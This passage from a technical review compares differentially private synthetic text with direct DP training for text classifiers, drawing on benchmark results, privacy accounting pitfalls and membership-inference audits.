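Modern models nearly solve the standard benchmarks without being trained on them, but the main results of the earlier comparisons don't include their generators' scores without such training. A high score after training on synthetic text can therefore come from what the classifier learned from the text itself, from the generator's existing ability to do the task, passed on through the text, or from an ability the classifier had before training.

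An experiment by Xie and colleagues shows why a model's starting score matters. At ε = 1, they trained models of several sizes on synthetic medical abstracts. The smallest BERT model, with 4.4 million parameters, predicted 22.9 per cent of next words correctly after training on text from GPT-3.5 and 23.1 per cent after training on text from a privately fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, reached 56.4 per cent with the GPT-3.5 text and 52.0 per cent with the GPT-2 text. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models can make better use of GPT-3.5's text. But they give no score for Llama-2 before this training, and its earlier training may account for much of the 56.4 per cent.

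### Giving the direct route the large model

A fairer comparison would start both methods from the same public model. The company would add label outputs to the 8-billion-parameter model and train it as a classifier with DP-SGD and LoRA. The larger model might also lose less accuracy to DP, just as RoBERTa-large lost less than RoBERTa-base.

None of the five main classification comparisons included this control. Liu and colleagues matched the models, but they tested factual questions, and both approaches performed about equally badly under DP.

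There is a cheap version of this control for anyone who already has a private generator. By Bayes' rule, a generator that can write a text from a label can also judge which label fits a text:

log [P(complaint | x) / P(other | x)] = log [P(x | complaint) / P(x | other)] + log [P(complaint) / P(other)]

The company uses the generator to compute the probability of each test message after the complaint prefix and after the prefix for other messages. It then classifies the message by comparing the two probabilities, correcting for how common each label is. If the generator classifies much better this way than BERT does after training on the synthetic corpus, accuracy is being lost in sampling the texts or in training BERT. If both do poorly, private fine-tuning probably failed to teach the generator the difference between the labels.

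### Distilling the large model into a small one

An 8-billion-parameter classifier may be too slow for the company's purpose. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher:

1. Train the large classifier on the real messages with DP-SGD.
2. Prompt a public model for unlabelled messages, without using private records.
3. Have the large classifier assign probabilities to the labels of each message, such as 80 per cent complaint and 20 per cent other.
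4. Train BERT on these messages and probabilities without noise.

By post-processing, BERT has the same ε as the large classifier. Like the synthetic route, this procedure uses the large public model, a noise-free final stage and unlimited text, but it uses the private records to train the large model to classify text instead of writing it. If distillation matched the synthetic route, the company would not need a private synthetic corpus to get an accurate small classifier. If the synthetic route did better, a likely reason would be the private details in its texts.

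The closest experiments concern language modelling. In *Differentially Private Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Text Generation* (2024), Flemings and Annavaram fine-tuned a large teacher model with DP-SGD, had it generate a corpus, and trained a student model on both the text and the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The student did markedly worse when they removed either the text or the probabilities. A synthetic corpus that stores only one label per text may therefore discard useful information. The company could recover some of it by using the Bayes formula to assign label probabilities to each synthetic message.

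*DP-OPD* (2026) removes the need to store a corpus or train the teacher with DP. The student generates text during training, the teacher supervises it, and DP-SGD is applied only to the student's updates. A small model trained directly with DP can therefore also draw on a large model's knowledge. The privacy guarantee holds only if the teacher has not learned from the private records without DP, because its feedback would then carry private information that clipping the student's gradients does not limit.

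Neither experiment tested classification. The well-matched comparison by Kurakin and colleagues would be the best place to add the missing controls. Training BERT and the convolutional network on film reviews from the unmodified generator would measure the effect of public knowledge alone. Training the same 8-billion-parameter model directly, then distilling it into both classifiers, would show whether the private corpus adds anything beyond access to a larger model.

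## Specialised text and knowledge the public model lacks

Most comparisons of DP synthetic data with direct DP training use reviews or news, which public models already generate well. Hospitals, banks and law firms hold text with terms and facts that a public model may have learned poorly or not at all. DP synthetic data has done much worse on such text. Direct DP training may also do poorly on it, but there is much less evidence.

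### Nine medical, financial and legal tasks

Sun and colleagues built SynBench, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, from nine specialised datasets. They compared text generated by DP fine-tuning, private evolution with Aug-PE, private fine-tuning of the diffusion model GENIE, and EPSVec. They tested values of ε from 0.5 to 4 and trained three classifiers on each corpus. Many of the classifiers had been pre-trained on text from the same field.

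The table shows one classifier per dataset. GENIE generated the diffusion text, and the other methods used Llama-3.2-1B. The scores are micro-F1 out of 100, calculated by pooling the decisions on all labels. The third column is the score from always predicting the most common label.

| Task | Records | Most common label | Real data, no DP | Fine-tuned generator, no DP | Fine-tuned generator, ε = 4 | Best of the four methods, ε = 4 |
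|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer hallmarks in research sentences | 10,301 | 9.1 | 71.7 | 48.2 | 11.6 | 22.9 (EPSVec) |
| Obesity and related diseases in discharge summaries | 620 | 53.2 | 82.6 | 68.9 | 50.2 | 63.3 (diffusion) |
| Drug side effects in patients' posts | 5,102 | 41.8 | 78.6 | 66.8 | 40.5 | 56.8 (Aug-PE) |
| Diagnosis groups in discharge summaries | 4,971 | 52.5 | 76.3 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 64.9 (Aug-PE) |
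| Sentiment of short financial news | 3,876 | 41.1 | 79.6 | 69.4 | 48.1 | 70.4 (EPSVec) |
| Sentiment of long financial news | 5,620 | 50.2 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 59.0 | 59.0 (fine-tuning) |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 9,543 | 65.6 | 88.9 | 86.6 | 71.0 | 71.0 (fine-tuning) |
| Legal reasoning in refugee cases | 7,999 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 58.3 | 30.3 | 51.0 (Aug-PE) |
| Subjects of EU laws | 4,942 | 36.1 | 89.9 | 63.4 | 35.9 | 57.3 (Aug-PE) |

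On cancer hallmarks classification, BERT-large scores 23.5 points lower when trained on synthetic text instead of the real sentences, even without privacy noise. Adding DP at ε = 4 lowers the score by another 36.6 points, to barely above what a classifier would get by always predicting the most common label.

Always giving the most common label scores 51.4 on refugee cases, so a score of 51.0 is slightly worse than this baseline. No method did significantly better than the baseline on refugee cases at any ε that Sun and colleagues tested. The fine-tuned generator at ε = 4 scored below the baseline on four of the nine tasks.

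No method is best on every dataset. Aug-PE leads on EU laws and drug side effects but scores only 7.1 on cancer hallmarks. EPSVec leads on cancer hallmarks and short financial news but scores 13.9 on the obesity task. At ε = 0.5, the diffusion model produced empty or random strings for four of the datasets. The last column of the table favours synthetic data because the best method was chosen using the test scores. Even so, on cancer hallmarks, tweets and long financial news, the best method recovers less than a quarter of the gain from real data.

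A larger privacy budget often made no difference. As ε rose from 0.5 to 4, the fine-tuned generator's scores on cancer hallmarks were 11.2, 9.7, 13.0 and 11.6. Sun and colleagues conclude that the methods probably fail to use the extra budget. As with directly trained classifiers, a flat curve suggests that something other than the noise limits accuracy.

The choice of base model seems to be part of the reason. When Sun and colleagues replaced Llama with OLMo-2, which also has about a billion parameters, the score on cancer hallmarks at ε = 4 rose from 11.6 to 25.5. On drug side effects, the same change raised the score without DP from 66.8 to 76.6 but lowered the score at ε = 4 from 40.5 to 21.9. The figures in the table therefore describe particular generators and settings, and others may do better. For example, SynBench does not test ACTG or CTCL, which give the generator more guidance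 about each text.

The datasets are also small for private fine-tuning, with at most 10,301 records. SynBench therefore cannot show how much of the loss comes from specialised text and how much from having too few records.

The benchmark also lacks an accuracy baseline for direct DP training. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers directly with DP on two of the datasets, but report only how well those classifiers resisted privacy attacks. The benchmark therefore shows that current synthetic data often fails on such tasks, but not whether direct training, which has to learn from the same few thousand records, would succeed. Sha and colleagues made direct training work on a small dataset, while Xie and colleagues did not. A hospital in this position would need to test it by training a model such as BiomedBERT, already trained on biomedical text, directly on its own records with DP.

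### How much contamination raises accuracy

If a model's pre-training data included the benchmark texts, its synthetic text can look better than a company could expect with truly private messages. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this contamination by pre-training their own model without the benchmark texts, but Liu and colleagues note that this model is not publicly available.

Choosing datasets newer than the model takes fewer resources, and Ochs and Habernal did this with app reviews written after GPT-2's release. But those datasets may be in the training data of later models. Restricting access to a dataset doesn't guarantee that its text stays out of training data either. The drug side-effect posts in SynBench are available only under a data agreement, yet Sun and colleagues estimate that 9.5 per cent of them appear in public web text.

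Sun and colleagues used OLMo-2 for their contamination test with 303 generators because the model's training data is public. They searched that data for the sentences about cancer research and separated the 5,360 that appeared in it from the 4,299 that did not. Each private dataset combined 4,000 sentences from these two pools, and the share that appeared in the training data rose from 0 to 100 per cent across the datasets.

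The gains were consistent but small, at 1.3 to 3.4 points on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is training on the real sentences. The largest gain took one classifier from 39.4 to 42.8, or about 2.3 points of ordinary F1. It is also less reliable than the others, because the researchers excluded 162 of that classifier's 909 runs, in which it predicted no label for any sentence.

The experiment varied only whether the model had been trained on the exact sentences. OLMo-2 had been trained on many other scientific papers in every condition, and that general exposure to the field may matter much more.

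Contamination might also mislead a company about which method to use. LoRA gave better synthetic text than full fine-tuning at every ε on two datasets with no detected overlap, but mostly did worse on two with some overlap. Sun and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning may be better at recovering memorised text, though they call the pattern only suggestive. A company's internal messages are unlikely to be in any public training data, so the results without overlap are the better guide.

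### Facts that the model has never seen

ContinuousBench tests whether DP synthetic text can pass on new knowledge. Liu and colleagues made two collections of about 200,000 texts. One describes 600 invented creatures in encyclopaedia entries, field journals and other formats. A typical question asks for the type of a creature called Boreling (the answer is "ice"). The other collection consists of news articles published after the model's training data ends. One question asks who refereed a cricket match between India and Pakistan in September 2025, and 648 of the articles contain the answer.

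In the main tests, each fact about the creatures appears in about 200 texts, and each fact from the news appears in at least 200. Differential privacy permits learning a fact this common. At ε = 1, privately counting the texts that state the fact requires adding noise with a standard deviation of only about 5, so a count of 200 is easy to tell from zero.

The researchers used Gemma 3 as the starting model for the synthetic text generator, for the model trained on its output, and for the model trained directly on the real texts with DP. The table shows the percentage of questions the 4-billion-parameter version answered correctly.

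| Training | Invented creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Real texts, no DP | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic texts, no DP | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic texts, ε = 100 | 3.8 | 25.9 |
| Real texts, direct DP, ε = 100 | 4.3 | 27.5 |
| Synthetic texts, ε = 10 | 2.9 | 19.6 |
| Real texts, direct DP, ε = 10 | 2.5 | 21.3 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. For synthetic texts at ε = 10, its main text gives 3.9 per cent for the creatures and 5.8 per cent for the news. The detailed results give a much higher 19.6 per cent for the news, but both news figures are far below the model's score without DP.

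Synthetic text generated without DP preserves nearly everything the model could have learned from the real texts. Adding DP removes almost all of it, even at ε = 100, which offers hardly any formal protection. Training directly with DP does little better, so the main loss must occur when the model learns from noisy gradients, before it generates any synthetic text.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the output of private evolution at ε = 10 correctly answered 0.2 per cent of the questions about creatures, compared with 1.0 per cent before training. The votes selected articles in the right style, but the generating model had made up the creatures in them.

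DP synthetic text preserves facts better when they appear in more of the original texts. For the 54 news questions with at least 800 supporting articles, accuracy was 16.7 per cent without training, 40.7 per cent after training on DP synthetic text at ε = 10, and 94.4 per cent after training on non-private synthetic text. Liu and colleagues found that DP synthetic text began to help only at around 600 supporting articles.

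### Why answering questions is harder than assigning labels

The DP synthetic texts about creatures still looked much like the real ones. Their MAUVE score was 0.73 at ε = 10, compared with 0.83 without DP and 0.87 between two halves of the real texts. The generator had learned the style and structure of the articles but not which creature had which properties.

A rough calculation shows why. DP-SGD used batches of about 500 texts here, so if half of all texts share a label, about 250 texts in each batch carry information about it. A fact found in 200 of 200,000 texts appears in an average of 0.5 texts per batch. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise in both cases, so the label's signal is about 500 times stronger relative to the noise.

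Clipping may make this worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that names and numbers produce large gradients because the model gives them low probability, and that clipping therefore shrinks the gradients of the texts with the most facts. This would help explain why raising ε from 10 to 100 hardly improved the results for the creatures. Training with clipping but no noise would test the idea.

Liu and colleagues also tested a model of the same size, 4 billion parameters, on familiar classification tasks. The last column shows how much of the gain from training on real data remains when the model trains on DP synthetic data instead.

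| Task | No training | DP synthetic, ε = 10 | Real data, no DP | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp sentiment | 95.5 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 77% |
| Film-review sentiment | 94.2 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 61% |
| Ratings of research papers | 51.3 | 55.4 | 61.9 | 39% |
| Questions about news | 14.1 | 19.6 | 70.4 | 10% |
| Questions about invented creatures | 1.1 | 2.9 | 96.4 | 2% |

The shares for the two sentiment tasks are imprecise because the possible gain was so small. Still, DP synthetic data keeps less of the gain on tasks that depend more on details found only in the private texts.

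The results for questions do not apply to every classifier. Recognising a complaint depends on how people express annoyance, which public models have already learned. But suppose the company calls its calendar "Falcon" internally, and staff label each message by product. "Falcon keeps logging me out" belongs under the calendar, and no public model could have learned this. If only a few hundred messages mention the name, a DP generator may never learn to use it, and a classifier trained on its synthetic messages will not learn what it means.

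Direct training could have an advantage on specialised text, because the classifier's gradient concerns only the label, while a generator's gradient has to cover every word of the message. The direct training in ContinuousBench does not test this, because that model also learned to predict whole texts. A company whose labels depend on internal names or codes should therefore compare both methods on those labels.

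MAUVE can also mislead in the opposite direction. On drug side effects in SynBench, text from the DP fine-tuned generator scored between 0.34 and 0.42 on MAUVE, while Aug-PE's text mostly scored about 0.02. Yet the classifiers trained on Aug-PE's text were clearly more accurate at every ε of 1 or above.

### Clinical notes and court cases

Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025) present a toolkit, *SynthTextEval*, for evaluating synthetic text in fields such as medicine and law. They tried it on 1,268 European court cases, where the classifier had to predict the country, and on clinical notes labelled with diagnosis codes. For each dataset, they fine-tuned one generator without DP and another at ε = 8, then trained BERT on the synthetic text.

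Classifiers trained on real text or non-private synthetic text were the most accurate, and those trained on DP synthetic text did worse. The synthetic court cases were on average about half as long as the real ones and used about half as many different words, although the generation settings partly determine this. The baseline was BERT trained on the real text without DP, so this comparison also doesn't show how well direct DP training would have done.

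The toolkit also tests coreference resolution, which depends more on the coherence of each document. The model must work out which words refer to the same person or thing, such as "the patient", "Mrs Smith" and "she". Ramesh and colleagues point out that a synthetic note can contain all the right words for a diagnosis and still contradict itself about who has it. Such errors might never affect a classifier, but they would affect a hospital that wanted to reuse the corpus for other tasks.

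### Small datasets

Fewer records mean more noise for both routes and make the results hard to measure. The obesity task in SynBench has 620 discharge summaries, averaging nearly 2,000 tokens each. When Sun and colleagues trained one medical classifier on the real summaries without DP, its average score over three runs was 77.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±43.5 points. Differences of a few points between private methods are uninformative on such a dataset. With another classifier, EPSVec's score even fell from 56.7 at ε = 0.5 to 13.9 at ε = 4, although a higher ε requires less noise.

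A larger generator does not reliably help. On 1.9 million Yelp reviews, Yue and colleagues got better classifiers from larger generators, but SynBench shows no such pattern under DP. The table gives the score at ε = 4, averaged over the classifiers for each task.

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects | 33.9 | 40.4 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
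| Short financial news | 42.2 | 40.6 | 22.1 | 41.1 |
| Refugee cases | 46.8 | 38.3 | 29.6 | 51.4 |

Almost none of these scores is higher than the score from always predicting the most common label, so the generators had probably learned too little for their size to matter. Without DP, the larger models generally did better.

Methods that leave the model unchanged have their own difficulties. Sun and colleagues tried private prediction on about 5,000 posts about drug side effects and got incoherent text at the recommended temperatures. Lowering the temperature made the text coherent, but about 90 per cent of the tokens then used privacy budget, which ran out before the corpus was large enough. Results for private evolution on the same posts show that it can still work with a few thousand records if the public model knows the subject.

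Comparisons with private evolution need some care, though, because Sun and colleagues found a bug in the public code for Aug-PE. With one common embedding model, running the nearest-candidate search on a graphics processor made most distances come out as zero, so the votes carried almost no information. Sun and colleagues worked around the bug, but it may have lowered Aug-PE's scores in other studies that used the same set-up.

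### Rare classes

A large dataset can still contain very small classes. If the company has a million messages and uses batches of 4,096, a batch holds about 1,200 of the 300,000 complaints, 12 of the 3,000 billing disputes and usually none of the 30 legal threats. The noise is the same for all three, so the rarest class is the first to disappear, whether the company trains a generator or a classifier.

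In ordinary training, the usual way to help a model learn rare examples is to show them more often or give them more weight. Both work poorly in direct DP training. Sampling a record more often weakens its privacy guarantee, and extra weight has little effect once the record's gradient has reached the clipping norm.

Whether extra synthetic examples help depends mostly on what the public model has already learned. Its training data included many legal threats, so it could write plausible ones from the label alone. It has no such knowledge of a class that exists only inside the company, such as a fault in one internal system.

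Overall scores hide these failures. In the paper-rating test set that Liu and colleagues used, only 17 of 2,798 reviews recommend strong rejection, so a classifier that never predicted this rating would lose 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Micro-F1, the measure in SynBench, also gives common labels most of the weight. For clinical notes, *SynthTextEval* keeps only the ten most frequent diagnosis codes, so it provides no evidence about rare diagnoses.

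Rare classes can be difficult to classify even without privacy noise. Ochs and Habernal used over a million app reviews to predict which of five ranges each review's upvote count fell into. Most reviews fall into the lowest ranges. BERT trained on the real reviews without DP reached 66 per cent accuracy, but its macro-F1, which counts every class equally, was only 34. Poor results on a rare class after DP training may therefore have little to do with DP, and the company needs a non-private baseline for each class to check whether they do.

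A DP generator can also miss a rare group of people within a common class. If only a few patients with a frequent diagnosis belong to a particular minority, the generator may learn to describe the diagnosis only as it appears in other patients. *SynthTextEval* therefore measures whether a classifier's errors differ by patients' race and gender. A company can similarly measure accuracy separately for each class and each important group of customers. If a class has only 17 test examples, one message changes its measured accuracy by about six percentage points, so the company may need to collect and label more examples first.

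## Checking the privacy of the corpus and the classifier

A stated ε protects people only under certain conditions, and several papers on both routes fail to meet at least one of them. The company should check these conditions before testing the corpus or the classifier, because a test cannot fix a guarantee that covers the wrong thing.

### One person with fifty messages

Suppose one customer wrote fifty of the million messages, and the company protects each message at ε = 4 and δ = 7 × 10⁻⁸. Treated as a single Gaussian step, this guarantee corresponds to a privacy loss of μ = 0.76. For a person with k messages, the loss is kμ. Suppose an attacker tries to tell who is in the data and accepts a 1 per cent rate of false alarms. The highest share of people in the data that any attack could then detect is

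detection rate = Φ(kμ − 2.33)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Guessing would detect 1 per cent.

| Messages by one person | Privacy loss | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 93% |
| 50 | 38 | practically 100% |

Real attacks usually do far worse than these limits. But for the customer with fifty messages, the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

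One remedy is to keep at most five messages per person and use five times the noise, which gives each person the protection that one message had before. Another is to make the person the privacy unit, by averaging the gradients of each person's messages before clipping. If the million messages come from 50,000 customers, there are only 50,000 units, so the noise has to be about twenty times as large for the same number of units per batch and the same number of steps. However, the averaging makes each person's gradient less erratic. In private evolution, each person's messages can share a single vote.

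The strength of the privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Kurakin and colleagues protect sequences of up to 512 tokens, enough for a full film review. If a hospital split a 2,000-token discharge summary into four sequences, the guarantee would apply to each one separately and would be weaker for the patient.

Even a user-level guarantee does not cover someone whom many other people write about, such as a support agent named in 200 complaints. Yue and colleagues warn that DP generally gives strong practical protection only when records are largely unrelated. They recommend removing duplicates and redacting identifiers in addition to using DP.

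### Whether δ is small enough

A program that publishes each real record word for word with probability δ, and otherwise outputs nothing, satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with ε = 0. The table shows the probability that this program would publish at least one record at the values of δ used in three papers.

| Rule for δ | Records | δ | Chance of publishing a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattern and colleagues, 1/(2n) | 25 | 0.02 | 40% |
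| Mattern and colleagues, 1/(2n) | 5,000 | 0.0001 | 39% |
| Yue and colleagues, 1/(n log n) | 1.9 million | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 7% |
| Sun and colleagues, 1/n² | 4,000 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.025% |

With 25 records, the rule that Mattern and colleagues used would let the program expose each person with a probability of 1 in 50. Adding records does not help, because the program would still publish half a record on average. The rule meets the usual advice to keep δ below 1/n, which shows that this advice is only a minimum.

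DP-SGD does not fail in this way. Its noise satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, with a smaller δ giving a larger ε. If a run is treated as a single Gaussian step, ε = 3 at δ = 0.02 corresponds to an ε of about 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The company should therefore restate both routes at the same small δ before comparing them.

### Steps that the accounting leaves out

The company can check the accounting by listing every step that uses real messages, with the privacy loss of each. Researchers most often leave out the loss from label counts, validation data and filters.

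Yue and colleagues saved the model at several points in training and kept the version that did best on 5,000 real validation reviews. Their ε covers the training reviews whichever version they keep, because the privacy accounting includes every training step. It does not cover the validation reviews, which influenced the choice of version without any added noise. If the company validates on customer text, it has to add noise to the validation scores or use public text instead.

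SynBench contains a more serious example. When Sun and colleagues ran EPSVec, they generated exactly as many texts per class as the real data contained. They also tuned the strength of the steering vector using a classifier trained on real records without DP, and acknowledge that their accounting does not cover this tuning. For the 620 discharge summaries in the obesity task, they took the real patients' complete sets of 16 disease labels and assigned them at random to synthetic summaries that shared the three most common labels.

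The labels of that corpus are therefore real patient data. If only one patient had a certain combination of diseases, it appears in the corpus because that patient was in the dataset. This does little harm in a benchmark on data that researchers already share, but a hospital that copied the set-up would publish its patients' diagnoses while claiming ε = 0.5.

### Records that the public model has already seen

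DP compares a release made with a record to one made without it, and both releases start from the same pre-trained model. Suppose that model learned a customer's phone number from a public forum and includes it in one of every hundred texts it generates. Removing the customer's message from the private data hardly changes how often the number appears, so the corpus can satisfy ε = 4 and still contain the phone number.

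Kurakin and colleagues write that such overlap may invalidate the guarantee. Sun and colleagues say more precisely that the guarantee is conditional on the pre-trained model. It still limits any further disclosure from the private stage, but it does not cover anything the pre-trained model had already disclosed. The same condition applies to BERT in direct training.

Before pre-training their own model, Kurakin and colleagues removed from its training data every sequence of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in the private data. A company that downloads a model can only search for such overlap, and only if the developers have published the training data. Meta has not published the data for its latest Llama models, so Sun and colleagues searched a public substitute. They also note that exact matching misses paraphrases. A 50-token search would also miss most short complaints.

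The simplest way to check internal messages is to compare their dates with the cutoff date of the model's training data. If customers wrote the messages after the cutoff, the training data cannot include them. For older messages, the main risk is that customers also posted the same text in public.

### How an audit complements the proof

The proof sets an upper limit on leakage, whatever the attack. An audit runs a particular attack and measures how much it finds, which gives a lower limit. For any test of whether a record was in the data, DP requires

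detection rate ≤ e^ε · false-alarm rate + δ

If the privacy guarantee holds at ε = 0.5, a test with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent can detect at most about 16.5 per cent of the records. A clearly higher detection rate means there is a mistake in the code, the accounting or the choice of privacy unit. The proof may still be wrong even if the rate is lower, since a better attack might succeed.

Mattern and colleagues list several published methods for private text that later turned out to violate DP. Small code changes can also violate the assumptions of a privacy proof. To fit long documents into memory, Sun and colleagues changed a DP library so that it stored the noise in the same number format as the gradients, whereas the proof assumes exact Gaussian noise. The effect is probably small, but only a test of the actual software could show it. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend an audit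 before anyone uses or shares a synthetic corpus.

### Planted records

In a canary test, the company adds invented records with recognisable details to the private data, runs the whole procedure, and looks for those details in the result. Yue and colleagues searched the synthetic text for their five planted details and also ranked each one among 10,000 similar candidates by the probability the generator assigned to it. Rank 1 means the true detail was the most probable candidate, while guessing would give an average rank of about 5,000.

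| Copies of each planted review | Average rank, no DP | Average rank, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,017 | 3,926 |
| 10 | 1 | 3,320 |
| 100 | 1 | 969 |

With a hundred copies, the private generator ranked the true details in the top tenth, although none of them appeared in its text. The per-review guarantee gives practically no protection to details copied a hundred times, so the only evidence that they stayed out of the corpus is this test, which included just five details. Yue and colleagues add that other ways of sampling from the generator might still extract them.

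Mattern and colleagues instead looked for near-copies of real training texts by comparing three-word sequences. Among 10,000 generated film reviews, they found at most one near-copy at ε = 3, six at ε = 8, and 23 without DP. They conclude that the private models leaked some training data, but a near-copy alone does not prove this, because short reviews often resemble each other by chance.

### Membership tests on the released text

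The membership test by Meeus and colleagues looks for fainter traces than copies. They prepared 1,000 test records and added about half of them, chosen at random, to the data of their non-private generator, 12 times each. Their most successful method had four steps:

1. Count the word pairs in the synthetic corpus.
2. Use these counts to calculate the probability of a test record.
3. Divide it by the record's average probability under four reference models, half of them trained with the record.
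4. Treat a high ratio as a sign that the record was in the data.

This test scored 0.74 for film reviews and 0.68 for news, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures come from the detailed results and are slightly higher than the paper's summary states. Looking for synthetic texts similar to the record scored 0.60 or below. The traces were small. On average, 4.9 of the four-word sequences in a 50-word test record appeared somewhere in the corpus if the record was in the data, and 4.1 if it was not.

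An attacker with access to the generator scored between 0.91 and 0.999. A record needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to be equally exposed to an attacker who had only the text. This is a strong reason to release the corpus and not the generator.

The best test records for the corpus also differ from the best ones for the generator. A string of random words is easy to detect in the generator, because the generator has to memorise it, but it leaves almost no trace in the corpus, because the generator rarely writes anything like it. Meeus and colleagues got better results from the corpus with records that had an ordinary beginning and an unusual end. For film reviews, these scored 0.76, compared with 0.67 for records that were unusual throughout. A company that planted only random strings would therefore underestimate the risk from its corpus.

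Repeating the test records makes leakage easier to measure, but the company can then no longer compare the result directly with the stated ε. If each record appears 12 times, the company has to use the guarantee for a group of 12 records, which is far weaker.

### The audit in SynBench

Sun and colleagues applied a similar test to corpora generated with DP. Their targets were real records rather than planted ones. They chose outliers, the records least like the rest, because these are probably the easiest to detect. For each setting, they drew 100 private datasets, added a random outlier to about half of them, and generated a synthetic corpus from each. The attacker saw only the synthetic corpus and could train reference models on similar data.

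Without DP, the test scored up to 0.82 on short financial news. With DP, most scores were low, but Sun and colleagues report a measurable signal even at ε = 0.5 in text from Aug-PE. The signal appeared on the obesity summaries, the short financial news, and PsyTAR, the collection of patients' posts about drug side effects. Membership signals are compatible with DP, which allows scores of up to 0.62 at ε = 0.5.

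More surprisingly, parts of the measured curves were above the theoretical limit. The curves for Aug-PE exceeded it at false-alarm rates of 10 to 20 per cent on PsyTAR and the obesity summaries, and of 80 to 90 per cent on the financial news. Those for the DP fine-tuned generator exceeded it only at rates above 80 per cent.

In the appendix, Sun and colleagues applied a stricter rule, repeating each attack 50 times and counting an exceedance only if the middle 95 per cent of the results was above the limit. Five of the 32 combinations of dataset, generator and ε still exceeded the limit somewhere on the curve, four of them only at its extremes, where each estimate depends on about five records. The fifth was Aug-PE on financial news at ε = 0.5, where the measured ε was about 0.1 too high at a false-alarm rate of 89 per cent.

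That excess amounts to about 0.3 of a record per run. Each run tested about 50 records that were in the data. At this false-alarm rate, any test must miss at least 3.3 of them on average if ε = 0.5, and missing 3.0 corresponds to an ε of 0.6. The runs also drew on the same pool of about 150 records, so they were not independent, and the spread between them probably understates the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues point to sampling variation and their choice of outliers, and call for more trials.

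They also suggest that earlier exposure in pre-training could explain the excess. Such exposure could strengthen the signal, since private training may reinforce text that the model has seen before. But it cannot push a correct DP procedure above its limit, because the pre-trained model is the same whether or not the record is in the private data. A real violation would have to come from faulty code or from private information that the privacy accounting leaves out, such as exact label counts. The evidence is too weak to show that a violation occurred.

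The measured leakage also did not follow ε closely. On PsyTAR, the test scored 0.39 on the corpus with ε = 4 and 0.58 on the one with ε = 0.5, which had much stronger protection. A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so at least part of this difference is probably chance.

### Different leakage at the same ε

Sun and colleagues also attacked the classifiers with three membership tests, comparing classifiers trained on synthetic text from a DP generator with classifiers trained directly with DP, both at ε = 2. Two of the tests, RMIA and LiRA, compare a classifier's output for a given record with the output of reference models. The third is simpler and uses the classifier's raw scores for each label.

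| Dataset and test | Synthetic, ε = 2 | Direct, ε = 2 | Synthetic, no DP | Direct, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsyTAR, RMIA | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| PsyTAR, LiRA | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| PsyTAR, raw scores | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Financial news, RMIA | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Financial news, LiRA | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Financial news, raw scores | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

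On PsyTAR, the classifier trained on synthetic text was more exposed under all three tests. Classifiers with the same ε can differ in this way because ε only sets an upper bound on exposure. At ε = 2, DP allows a score of up to e²/(1 + e²), or 0.88, and every private result in the table is far below that.

How close a classifier comes to the ceiling depends on the rest of the procedure. The privacy accounting is based on an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, while a real attacker sees only the result of training. A generator learns from every word of a post and can pass traces of its wording on to the corpus, whereas a directly trained classifier learns only which label the post should get. The public model's training data may also include some of the PsyTAR posts, which could strengthen the signal in the synthetic route.

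The comparison is still weak evidence that the synthetic route leaks more in general. On financial news, the directly trained classifier was more exposed in two of the three tests. On PsyTAR, the direct classifier scored lower without DP than with it, although removing the noise should make a classifier leak more. The tests may have been too weak to detect what the direct classifiers had memorised. Sun and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

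### What outsiders can see

The two routes also differ in what an attacker can learn without knowing what to look for.

| Release | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Synthetic corpus | Read it, search it for names and numbers, count its word pairs |
| Generator | Write any number of prompts and compute the probability of any text |
| Classifier weights | Compute the exact error on any message the outsider already has |
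| Classifier behind an interface | See the label, and perhaps the confidence, for such a message |

Someone who is only browsing a corpus can come across a phone number in it. A classifier such as BERT does not write text, so an attacker normally needs a candidate message to test. The company can also limit queries to the classifier's interface, return labels without confidence scores, or switch the interface off, but it cannot recall a corpus that others have downloaded.

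Staff can read the corpus before releasing it, which Yue and colleagues count among its advantages. Reading cannot replace a membership test, but it can reveal that the generator writes account numbers. Staff can then redact the numbers from the training messages and train the generator again. They could not find such a problem by reading a classifier's 110 million weights.

A company that needs only a classifier can avoid most of this difference by training on the synthetic corpus without releasing it. It then publishes only the classifier, as it would with direct training.

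## What each route costs in computing and privacy budget

Direct DP training usually takes less computing for a single classifier, because it runs DP-SGD on a model only the size of BERT. The synthetic route runs DP-SGD on a generator that may be many times larger, but only once, no matter how many classifiers the company trains afterwards.

| Stage | Direct DP training | DP synthetic corpus |
|---|---|---|
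| DP training on the real messages | A small model, once per classifier | A large generator, once |
| Sampling text | None | Thousands to millions of texts |
| Ordinary training | None | A small model, once per classifier |
| Privacy budget | Each classifier uses more | Only the generator uses it |

### Why DP training takes longer

Ponomareva and colleagues identify clipping as the slowest part of DP-SGD. It needs the gradient of each record, but most software computes one gradient for a whole batch and doesn't give easy access to the individual ones. DP training also needs larger batches, which add more computation.

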